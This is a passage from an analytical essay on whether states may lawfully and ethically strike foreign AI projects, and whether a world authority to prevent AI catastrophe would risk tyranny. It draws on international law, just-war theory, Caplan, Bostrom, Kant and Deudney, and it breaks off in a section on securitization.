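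Fear of defeat could still outweigh such caution. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's best AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Doubt would then restrain the government less, and there would be little time for diplomacy. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation leading to disaster. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively.

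A war involving AI could also begin over Taiwan, a major chipmaker whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side might believe it was stronger. One side might enter the confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. AI could also leave leaders with less time to think.

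Fearon considers a planned nuclear first strike unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which two governments each fear that the other will strike first. Once fighting began over Taiwan, many of the usual reasons for sparing a rival's data centers would no longer apply. Mueller notes that either power might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy and armed forces, or to force concessions, even if fear of superintelligence had played no part in starting the war.

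## Whether law and ethics can permit a preventive strike

Even if a government judged a strike worth the risk of war, it might have no right to launch it. A state that decides alone to bomb another state's AI project almost certainly violates international law, however dangerous the project is. Moral philosophers are more open to preventive force, but an attack on an AI project would be hard to justify under the conditions they set.

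### Self-defence and the *Caroline* test

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. A government practising MAIM could therefore break the law just by announcing that it would bomb a rival's data centers. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace and security.

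Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to use force in self-defence only after it has been attacked. Most lawyers think a state may act slightly earlier, under a standard that comes from an incident in 1837. A British force from Canada crossed the border and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was helping Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that such self-defence required an overwhelming necessity that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In modern terms, the attack must be imminent, force must be the only way to stop it, and the defender may use only as much force as is needed to stop it.

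Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen applied these rules to AI in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which summarises their chapter in a 2024 book. They concluded that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, so the US government could not claim self-defence against it.

Covert sabotage is easier to defend legally. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations, including ones that corrupt the data used to train a Chinese model, would not count as "force", so the attacker would not need to claim self-defence. Such an operation might still break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs if it tried to coerce China over something China is entitled to decide for itself. MAIM could easily break this rule, since its purpose is to make a rival give up a project. Stuxnet is harder to classify because many lawyers consider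 it a use of force, but no state has officially called it one.

A minority of lawyers and governments would drop the requirement that an attack be imminent when the threat is a weapon of mass destruction. They argue that a state may use its "last window of opportunity" to strike a hostile rival that could attack in the foreseeable future. This argument fits AI well, because the last chance to stop a project may come long before it harms anyone. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, rejects the argument in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) because it would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war. Even on a generous reading, he would require persuasive evidence that the rival had taken concrete steps towards an attack, which a company training a model has not done.

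States have tested the limits of self-defence mainly against nuclear programmes. When Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, the United States joined a unanimous Security Council in condemning the raid, arguing that a state's capacity to injure or destroy another was not enough to justify force. Lawyers disagreed more over Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends it as a lawful response to an imminent attack. Gill and Marko Milanovic consider it unlawful. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, Milanovic denies that a state may attack a weapons programme merely because an enemy might use the weapons one day.

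When the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, it told the Security Council by letter that any judgment about whether a threat is imminent must take account of decades of Iranian misconduct. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who once helped draft such letters, answers that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time and that more talks were due the following week. If past misconduct can make a threat imminent, almost any rival will count as an imminent threat.

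Repeated violations have not created a new legal right. Gill explains that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that a new exception would need the acceptance of nearly every state. He acknowledges that other states sometimes tolerate an unlawful use of force, as they did with the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999. In his view, such an action is excusable only if there is virtually no chance of a negotiated settlement and the attacker uses no more force than the emergency requires. A single strike on a training run might meet the second condition, but it would fail the first if the attacker had never offered to limit its own AI.

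### What the Security Council could authorize

After the Iraq war, a United Nations high-level panel (2004) considered whether a state may act alone against a threat that is real but not imminent. It answered that a state with good arguments and evidence should take them to the Security Council, which can authorize force even against a distant threat. The panel reasoned that if the Council refuses, there will by definition be time to try persuasion, negotiation or deterrence, and to reconsider force later.

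This reasoning is weaker for AI than for most weapons, since the last chance to stop a project may pass while governments are still negotiating. But the panel also warned that in a world full of possible threats, "allowing one to so act is to allow all," and that reason still applies.

The panel also proposed five criteria for deciding whether a lawful use of force would be legitimate.

| Criterion | What the supporters of an AI strike would have to show |
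|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | The project could cause a disaster, and is not merely large |
| Proper purpose | The main aim is to avert the danger, which is hard to show for a state with a similar project of its own |
| Last resort | There are reasonable grounds to think that talks, sanctions and inspections would fail |
| Proportional means | The attack uses the least force that would remove the threat |
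| Balance of consequences | The attack has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to leave the world worse off than inaction would |

A resolution to authorize force needs nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on force. The United States and China could therefore each veto a resolution authorizing an attack on its own data centers.

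*The Best Available Self-Defense* (Khachatryan, 2026) recounts that in March 2026 the UN Security Council voted 13 to 0 to demand that Iran stop attacking its neighbours. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes that had started the war. Davit Khachatryan, an Armenian law lecturer, attributes this omission to the American veto and stresses that the omission did not make the strikes lawful.

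### Whether a treaty could authorize force against outsiders

The members of an AI ban could agree to let one another strike banned projects on their territory, since force used with a state's consent does not violate the UN Charter. They could not consent for other states, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and it forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation.

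The MIRI draft nevertheless allows members to attack non-members. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent, but that chapter gives the Security Council, not individual states, the power to use force. If members bombed a country outside the treaty, that country could lawfully defend itself and ask its allies to help.

Even a member's breach would not normally justify force. Khachatryan makes this point about the ceasefire with Iran. A state that breaks an agreement is legally responsible, but the other side may respond only with measures short of force, and armed reprisals are illegal. To try to get around this, the MIRI draft would have members consent to force in advance. A government facing a strike would presumably withdraw its consent, and lawyers could then dispute whether that consent was still valid.

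The sounder route is for the Security Council to make the treaty's limits binding on every member of the United Nations. It did something similar in 2004, when it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. If the United States and China both wanted an AI ban, they would need nine votes in total, including their own, and would have to persuade only three other countries not to veto it. This would be slower than acting under Article XII, but a country that had never signed the treaty could no longer say that the rule did not apply to it.

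### A data center as a target

Even a state that goes to war lawfully may attack only military objectives, and all other objects count as civilian. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

A data center running an army's targeting software could qualify as a military target. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, finds no public information showing whether the Amazon sites that Iran attacked in March 2026 were supporting military operations, as Iran claimed. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) judges that the attacks were likely war crimes. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, but Moffet and Travers had too little information to say whether those strikes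 were lawful.

A training run is harder to classify than a military cloud service. "Purpose" includes intended future use, so a company's data center might be a lawful target if it were training a model for an army. A commercial model that outsiders fear only because it might escape control does not fit the definition, since an accident is not military action. An attacker would have to argue that preventing the accident was itself a military advantage, which is a very broad reading of the term.

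Proportionality means different things in self-defence and in targeting, as the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* explains. In self-defence, it limits the total force to what is needed to avert the attack. In targeting, it forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. A small chance of preventing a disaster some years away is not a very concrete or direct advantage.

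Bombing a commercial data center could do great harm to civilians, because the center may serve hospitals, banks and water systems, and a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. Moffet and Travers cite the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, which treats a cyberattack on an entire data center as indiscriminate if the center is mainly civilian and the attacker could have disabled only the military servers. A campus used only to train AI models would be easier to attack lawfully, because fewer people depend on it, but its engineers, guards and electricians would still be civilians. UNIDIR leaves open whether such workers could ever lose their protection by working at a data center that serves an army.

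Companies also rent computing power abroad. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, an attack on the data center would be an attack on Malaysia, which might know nothing about the project. Khachatryan argues that no theory of self-defence justifies striking a state that has not attacked, and so considers Iran's strikes on civilian sites in the Gulf indefensible.

### What philosophers say about prevention

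The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks the *Caroline* test is too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a state may strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat". The enemy must clearly intend to injure it and be preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He thinks Israel met this standard in June 1967. He does not think a state may attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour is becoming stronger, which was the usual argument for wars to preserve the balance of power in eighteenth-century Europe.

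Waiting could well increase the risk from a project close to superintelligence, but an intention to injure is much harder to establish. A government that fears domination usually has to infer its rival's intentions from what the rival is building, an inference Walzer rejects. If the government instead fears that its rival will lose control of the AI, there is no hostile intention to establish.

In "Preventive War" (2004), David Luban worries more about the rule a preventive attack would establish than about whether that one attack would do good. Leaders often misjudge threats, and a general permission to attack future threats would apply to so many pairs of rivals that war could become routine. The permission would also create new grounds for attack. If India may attack Pakistan because Pakistan could become dangerous, Pakistan has good reason to fear India and may claim the same right.

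Luban allows a narrow exception for a state threatened by a "rogue state", meaning one with a militaristic and violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing ability to do harm. This exception depends mainly on what kind of state is building the weapon, whereas proposals to strike AI projects often consider only what the project could do, and so would apply to a peaceful democracy as much as to a dictatorship.

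Jeff McMahan holds that people are liable to attack, meaning that killing them would not wrong them, only if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. A preventive war seems to kill people who have not yet done anything wrong, but he argues in "Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent" (2006) that people can become responsible before an attack begins, much as someone who joins a murder plot is already partly to blame for it. Still, many soldiers in a country that has not attacked anyone may have done little or nothing to become liable.

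On this view, an executive who knowingly took a 10% risk of killing everyone might be liable even without meaning any harm. An engineer who sincerely believed the model was safe would be less responsible, and an electrician would be hardly responsible at all. Since a missile would kill all three, a strike would have to be justified as the lesser evil, which means it must prevent far more harm than it causes. Its supporters therefore need to know how likely the catastrophe is.

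### Iraq as a test of acting on uncertain intelligence

In September 2002 the Bush administration adopted a doctrine that closely resembles the case for striking AI projects. Its *National Security Strategy* argued that the United States had to rethink what counted as an imminent threat when facing terrorists and rogue states. The greater the threat, it said, the stronger the case for acting early, even if the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain.

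That October, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November. On March 7, 2003, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

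American investigators then searched Iraq, found no stockpiles, and concluded that its nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

The invasion of Iraq is a poor legal precedent for prevention. Just Security points out that the United States argued that Iraq had seriously breached the Council's ceasefire terms from the earlier Gulf War, and did not claim a right of preventive self-defence. The Council deadlocked over the invasion, which the Stanley Center's *Capturing the 21st Century* (2004) called a crisis for the United Nations.

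Iraq is a more useful test of the doctrine's reasoning. The intelligence agencies had some grounds for suspicion, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors for years. That history made it easy to read missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The inspectors were getting closer to the truth than the agencies were, and a few more months of inspections would probably have made this harder to ignore.

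One mistaken war doesn't prove that waiting is always right, and someone who expects extinction may accept some false alarms. But a mistaken strike on an AI project would be harder to recognize. Investigators could search Iraq for weapons after the invasion. If a government destroyed a half-trained model, people might never learn whether the finished model would have been dangerous, and the government could keep believing that it had prevented a catastrophe.

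### Whether a bid for dominance is aggression

Hendrycks and Khoja try to remove the legal and moral difficulty by arguing that the state building superintelligence is the aggressor. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself unilateral and coercive and could count as an act of war. They argue that sabotage that keeps some balance of power would then be self-defence, and proportionate because the threatened state's survival was at stake.

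They accept that few people see the development of superintelligence this way yet, but note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The law is against preventive strikes for now, as the American position on Osirak shows. Corn and Jensen also considered whether China's AI research could itself be a use of force or an illegal intervention. They thought it extremely unlikely to be a use of force and, in most cases, not an illegal intervention. The comparison with mutual assured destruction does little to support a strike either, because each superpower built an arsenal that could destroy the other and neither treated the other's arsenal as an act of war.

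Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the two arsenals balanced each other, whereas a monopoly on superintelligence would leave no balance. That difference is real, but it shows only that building superintelligence would endanger others. To call it aggression, they must also show an intention to dominate. A government may want superintelligence to cure diseases, or because it fears that a rival will build it first. Outsiders may be unable to tell which motive a government has, and both sides in a race may have the same motives. If building superintelligence were aggression whatever the motive, the most likely aggressor today would be the United States, whose companies are ahead.

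Their argument would be much stronger against a government that had announced it would use superintelligence to disarm everybody else. Such a statement would show the hostile intention that Walzer requires, but it would still not make an attack imminent under the *Caroline* test.

### The expected-value argument and its critics

Many supporters of force would set these categories aside and compare the likely results of striking and waiting. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A strike would cut that danger by a fifth, to 8%, but carries a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Let *p* be the original danger, *f* the fraction that the strike removes, *w* the chance of nuclear war, and *k* the number of times worse extinction is than that war. If nothing else matters, the strike is right when

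*p* × *f* × *k* > *w*.

| Danger removed | Badness of extinction compared with nuclear war | Weighted benefit | Weighted cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth (2 points) | Equal | 2 | 5 | Wrong |
| A fifth (2 points) | Ten times as bad | 20 | 5 | Right |
| A fiftieth (0.2 points) | Ten times as bad | 2 | 5 | Wrong |

The calculation helps show what the two sides disagree about. Two people who accept the same 10% danger could reach opposite conclusions because one cares more about future generations or the other thinks the project would soon restart elsewhere.

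Critics worry first that a large *k* could let a leader justify nearly any war against nearly any AI project. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could put *k* at a million. The strike would then be right even if it removed only slightly more than one two-millionth of the danger. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for reasoning in which a tiny chance of preventing an enormous loss outweighs almost any harm that is likely to happen now.

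In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio denies that concern about AI depends on tiny probabilities. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. This is a good argument for safety research and regulation but a weaker one for an airstrike, which has to be judged by how much that one strike would reduce the danger. The reduction could be tiny even if the danger is not.

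Fanaticism is also hard to avoid by ignoring small chances. Hayden Wilkinson argues in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022) that the alternatives have strange results too. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success for a vastly larger benefit. If they keep accepting such trades, they end up preferring a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. To stop, they must at some point refuse a trade much like the ones they have already accepted. A government can still doubt its own estimates without solving this puzzle.

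The estimates are very doubtful. With *k* at 10, the verdict depends on whether the strike would cut the danger by more than half a percentage point, and nobody can measure the danger of superintelligence that finely. Bengio writes that survey figures of this kind are not enough on their own to decide policy. The same officials would usually estimate both the danger and the chance of war, and a frightened government may overstate the first and understate the second. In 2002 American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs, even though the weapons were of a familiar kind and the agencies had studied the country for years.

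Any other government can make the same calculation, which is Luban's objection expressed in numbers. China could apply it to an American project, and Russia to both, each using its own estimates. If the strike in the table's second row encouraged other governments to launch four more, each with its own 5% chance of nuclear war and none making AI safer, the combined chance of war would be about 23%. The weighted harm would then rise from 5 to 23, exceeding the benefit of 20.

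## Whether a world authority would be worse than the danger it prevents

If one government may bomb a rival's AI project, others can claim the same right. A world authority could prevent this by reserving the use of force for itself, but then there might be nobody strong enough to stop it if it abused its power. Critics of world government worried about this long before AI.

### Kant's warning

The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that independent states live under a constant threat of war, even in peacetime, because they have no common law above them. He thought that in theory they should do what individuals do and accept shared laws backed by force, in a union that would eventually include every nation. But states don't want this, and "reject in practice what is correct in theory". He therefore proposed a league of free states that would keep the peace without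 power to coerce its members, and admitted that war might break out anyway.

In the essay's *First Supplement*, Kant also argues that separate states, even though they tend to fight, are better than one power that absorbs the rest. He reasons that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that the result is a "soulless despotism" that eventually collapses into anarchy.

Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), finds two reasons in Kant's work to fear that a world state would become despotic. Its citizens would be so remote from its decisions that most would stop paying attention, and Kant relied on public criticism to reform governments. Its rulers would also have no foreign rivals. Kant thought the danger of war made rulers tolerate some freedom, because they needed wealth to be strong and free people produced more of it. Some scholars, such as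 Pauline Kleingeld, think Kant objected only to a world state created by violence. Fang disagrees, but accepts that a world state would not have to be despotic.

If the authority governs only AI, the point about rivals is weaker, since states would still compete in everything else. But the point about public attention is stronger, because few voters would follow an argument about chip registers and FLOP limits. Kant also defined despotism as a government carrying out laws it made itself. MIRI's draft treaty comes close to this, because the same Executive Council adopts the rules, oversees the inspectors and reviews every attack.

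### Caplan's totalitarian threat

The economist Bryan Caplan developed the modern version of the objection in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's regime lost a war within thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

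*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his answer. Totalitarian regimes ended when foreign armies defeated them or when a new leader relaxed control, partly because the leader saw that freer countries were doing better. A regime could try to shield its future leaders from foreign influence, but would then fall behind its rivals.

A totalitarian world state would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer neighbour for anyone living in it to envy. Surveillance could help it find dissidents, and longer lifespans for its leaders could postpone the choice of a successor. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is any movement towards world government.

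He also gives rough odds that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with free reproductive choice | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

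The 25% includes cases in which a dictator unites the world, so these figures don't show that uniting the world would itself make lasting tyranny 250 times as likely. The risk from a union that states had freely designed could be much lower.

North Korea is another difficulty for Caplan's account. Its regime has survived two successions beside a much richer and freer South Korea, so the example of a foreign country does not always weaken a dictatorship. This offers little reassurance about a world state, though, because its rulers would not have to worry about foreign armies, as North Korea's have.

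Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on the extracts, argued that a world government would also leave a would-be despot without a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for seizing extraordinary powers. That is true, but despots can also use domestic enemies as an excuse. An authority created to prevent extinction would have an especially good excuse, because it could accuse any opponent of putting everyone's life at risk.

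In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that AI and the others were not clearly more dangerous to his readers than flying. He warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government that then turned totalitarian. If the worries are overblown, a world authority is clearly worse than the danger it prevents, but someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction from AI could accept all his figures about tyranny and still disagree with him about world government.

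### How likely a permanent tyranny is

A more recent version of the 80,000 Hours profile sets out three conditions for lasting totalitarianism. Such a regime must emerge, come to dominate all or much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. It could gain dominance by force, or by capturing a great power or a global institution that already had the necessary powers.

The profile estimates a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, will make entrenchment possible within roughly a century, a 25% chance that someone would then try, and a 5% chance that the attempt would succeed. The combined chance is about 0.3%. Caplan's 5% is close to this, because it covers a thousand years and comes to about 0.5% a century if the risk is constant.

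80,000 Hours estimates that only 5% of attempts would succeed, partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Under a world authority, there might be no outside power able to resist. If the chance of success rose to 50%, the overall risk would rise to about 3%.

Suppose that a lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction, and that an authority would halve a 10% risk of extinction. It would then remove five percentage points of extinction risk and add less than three points of tyranny risk, so it would be worth having. If it removed only two points of extinction risk, it would do more harm than good. If it added anything like Caplan's 25 points of tyranny risk, it would do far more harm than good. These figures are far too uncertain to settle the question, but they show that neither the risk of tyranny nor the risk of extinction automatically decides whether an authority is worth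 having.

How the authority uses AI may matter more than its formal powers. 80,000 Hours thinks that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to a permanent tyranny rely on advanced AI. A dictator could solve the problem of succession by ordering an AI system to keep enforcing the same policies after the dictator's death, with many copies and error-correcting software to stop its goals from changing.

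The tyranny objection is much stronger against a global AI monopoly than against a global ban. An authority that stopped everyone, itself included, from building advanced AI would deny a future tyrant the most useful tool. An authority that built advanced AI on the world's behalf, much as Baruch wanted an international body to do with atomic energy, would control that tool and have no rival.

### Bostrom and his critics

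In his 2019 paper, Bostrom discusses global surveillance as protection against a civilisation-destroying "black ball" technology, but he also acknowledges most of the dangers his critics raise. Despots could use better surveillance to prevent rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on everybody, and people who knew that someone was always recording them might become bland and cautious. A world government could end useful competition between states and drift away from the public interest. One captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

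He answers that surveillance and global governance could bring benefits besides survival, such as less crime, fewer wars and lower military spending. He leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the harms overall. In its profile, 80,000 Hours therefore considers it a mistake to describe him as an advocate of a global surveillance state.

Some critics go further than his list and argue that, even judged on survival alone, the authority would make civilisation less safe. To stay in power, it would need better weapons than anyone who might rebel, and Bostrom suggests that it could keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break away. It would therefore have a reason to look for the inventions it was supposed to prevent, and might draw a black ball itself. An AI authority could face this temptation from the start, because its inspectors would need to understand the most advanced systems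 and its police would want to use them.

These critics also expect the authority to suppress harmless inventions that might enrich its challengers, and to persecute dissenters. Governments have committed many of history's worst mass killings against their own people. A world government that did the same could cause a disaster on the scale that Bostrom wants to prevent.

A world authority might also have the power to prevent a catastrophe but lack the will to use it. National governments could easily stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but many don't because organised interests want the subsidies. A world government would probably face the same pressures, with even less influence from voters.

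The critics would rather let many independent researchers work quickly and hope that someone finds a defence in time. But a black ball, by definition, has no easy remedy. Bostrom's defenders add that inventing a defence is not enough, since a vaccine, for example, has to reach billions of people, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once.

Rivalry between states corrects many errors. If one government wrongly bans a useful medicine, patients elsewhere can show that it works. But when one bad decision is enough to kill everyone, the risk grows with the number of states deciding separately. If ten states each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a fatal training run, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A single authority could be several times as careless as any one of these states and still be safer than all ten together.

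This is a good argument for having one decision-maker on that question, but not for giving the same body control over medicine, energy or free speech. It also applies mainly to the danger of losing control of AI. If the danger is that someone will use AI to dominate everyone else, a single decision-maker would itself pose that danger.

Michael Huemer's *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) shows how hard it can be to dismiss the argument for surveillance. Huemer is a libertarian philosopher, and the title is partly a joke. He expects technology to become cheaper and more powerful until one person could destroy humanity, and he thinks someone among eight billion people would. Governments may not know in advance which technologies to restrict, and attack is usually cheaper than defence. He can think of one remaining option, which is to watch everyone closely, government officials above all, and he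 ends by asking his readers for a better one.

One reader answered that the state is an existential risk too, because it has long been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed but pointed out that this doesn't solve the problem of stopping a lone killer. But his argument is about technologies that anyone can use, and the most advanced AI still needs thousands of chips.

### Whether a ban would give governments much more power

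Yudkowsky and Soares use this fact to answer the charge of tyranny. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that governments already regulate so much that banning one more technology would add very little to their power. Treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism, and governments have banned chemical weapons too. A ban on superintelligence would also bind governments. Yudkowsky and Soares think it need not intrude on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do, if the world acts soon.

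This is convincing about the chips, since few households would come near the MIRI draft's limit of 16 undeclared H100 chips. There is precedent for the inspections too, since international inspectors already visit commercial chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

The limits on research are harder to reconcile with the claim. States have controlled dangerous knowledge before, and American law has restricted information about the design of nuclear weapons since 1946. But few people need to know how to build a warhead, whereas companies and universities worldwide study ways to train AI more efficiently. Enforcing the MIRI draft's limits on research and publication would give governments a power over what people may write that chemical inspectors lack. Governments would have to decide which mathematics was dangerous, and could easily stretch the category to cover work that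 merely embarrassed them.

The ban might also become more intrusive with time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that useful AI research might be possible on a consumer laptop within perhaps ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, so they want to halt both. If the research ban only halved progress, so that the computation needed for a given ability fell 1.7-fold a year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to one in about five years to keep the same margin of safety. If the ban stopped nearly all progress and the computation needed fell only 1.2-fold a year, this would take about 15 years.

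The comparison with nuclear controls is fair for the first years of a ban that works well. It becomes less fair if research continues in secret, because governments would then have to choose between watching many more people and letting the ban fail. Requiring governments to renew the ban openly every few years would make it harder for emergency powers to grow unnoticed, but it would also give countries a regular chance to leave.

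### Who would create it and who would control it

A true world authority would demand more of the great powers than a limited ban, because they would have to obey it rather than just agree to it. Kant remarked that each state sees its majesty in being subject to no outside legal restraint. Few people support a world authority, even among those who want stronger global institutions. IAI's *The controversial case for a world government* notes that committed cosmopolitans such as Martha Nussbaum and Jürgen Habermas reject a world state.

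The great powers also have a more practical reason to refuse, which is that a world authority could not credibly commit to respecting their independence. If it were strong enough to compel the United States or China, it would be strong enough to break any such promise. They could keep their nuclear weapons as protection, but then they could defy the authority, and giving the weapons up would mean trusting it forever. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan in 1946 partly because it expected the Americans to command a majority, and neither Washington nor Beijing has more reason to trust an international majority today.

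Force could overcome a refusal, but only through the kind of war that the authority is supposed to prevent. The objection that creating a world government might do more harm than the government could make up for goes back to Rousseau in 1756, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. It is especially strong now that the states most likely to resist have nuclear weapons. Forethought's scenario, in which the first AGI project grows into a world government, might avoid a war, but only by building the AI that many supporters of a world authority want to stop.

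A disaster might change governments' minds. In another essay, which Fang quotes, Kant suggested that constant wars might eventually drive states into a union against their will. An AI accident that killed thousands of people could have a similar effect. But the first great accident might not be survivable, and frightened governments might design the authority badly, for example by giving it sweeping powers within weeks and leaving the safeguards for later.

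Even governments willing to create a world authority would have to agree on who controlled it. Each obvious way of sharing votes would alarm some government with the power to refuse.

| How states share votes | Who would gain most | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each country | Small states | Great powers would not let them decide, and about half of all countries are autocracies |
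| By population | India and China, with about a third of humanity | The United States would have a small share |
| By wealth or AI capacity | The United States and China | Most of humanity would have little say |

80,000 Hours takes its figure for autocracies from the research institute V-Dem. Given that figure, a world authority made up of today's governments would not be a democracy, even if every government had an equal vote. Forethought's coalition of democracies would avoid this problem, but China would have no reason to obey it.

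Member countries might later want to leave. Pavković (2015), in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*, discusses secession as a problem for a world state built to end the nuclear danger. A country that left could start making the forbidden weapons or training the forbidden AI. If the authority let it go, the ban would collapse. If the authority used force to stop it, the result would be a civil war no less deadly than an international one.

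### Deudney's alternative

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people need protection both from violence between states that have no common restraint and from oppression by a government that nobody can restrain. He proposes an arrangement between anarchy and world government, a federal-republican union in which states bind one another and no single center rules them. He calls this kind of order "negarchy".

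Deudney's main historical model is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to fight one another but kept their own governments and militias, and the federal government had a small army and divided powers. For nuclear weapons, he favours deep arms control and arrangements that stop any one government from using the weapons alone. Unlike Kant's league, which would rely on its members' goodwill, Deudney's union would put obstacles in the way of a member that changed its mind.

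Applied to AI, the idea might mean that every large data center would have inspectors from several countries, and that its chips would perform a large training run only after each of those countries sent a code. No world police force would own the chips or hold all the codes. A president who wanted to build a superintelligence in secret would have to expel the inspectors and bypass the locks on the chips, which would warn the other countries. Because a large training run takes months, they might have time to respond.

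Such a union would answer much of the tyranny objection, because it would have no center for anyone to capture. It would be slower than an authority with its own police, and a single member could block even useful work. But making it easy to refuse is attractive when the technology might be fatal. The union would help much less once dangerous training runs needed only a few chips, because foreign inspectors would have too many sites to watch.

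The great powers might still reject it. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, today's authoritarian nuclear powers could see such a union as disguised American dominance. Giving each side equal control of the codes and inspectors would reduce this suspicion, but China and the United States would still have to let each other into their most valuable laboratories.

Critics also object that only a government with a monopoly of force could end the danger for good. Deudney's own model, the American union, partly supports them. It broke down over slavery in 1861, and the victors of the civil war that followed built a stronger central government. If a member of an AI union seized its own data centers, the others would likewise have to decide whether to use force against it, even though it might have nuclear weapons.

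## How arguments about AI risk are used to justify extreme state action

Before a government bombs a foreign data center or submits to a world authority, someone has to convince it that survival is at stake and that the normal rules no longer apply. Political scientists have studied this kind of persuasion since the 1990s, and some have recently applied their work to AI. Two arguments for extreme measures are that AI could kill everyone and that China could win an AI race. So far, the second seems to have influenced governments more.

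### How a danger becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the main theory, securitization, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In this process, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts the claim, and measures outside normal politics become acceptable.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, illustrates the idea with a coal plant near a border. If the plant's smoke killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country, hardly anyone would expect the neighbour to bomb it, but if a missile from the plant's country killed five, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. The responses differ partly because the missile was fired with hostile intent, and partly because people are used to treating missiles as a security matter and smoke as an environmental one.

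Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME contains every part of the process except the last, the audience's agreement.

| Part of the process | What it means | Yudkowsky's article |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Someone with enough authority to get a hearing | A well-known writer on AI risk |
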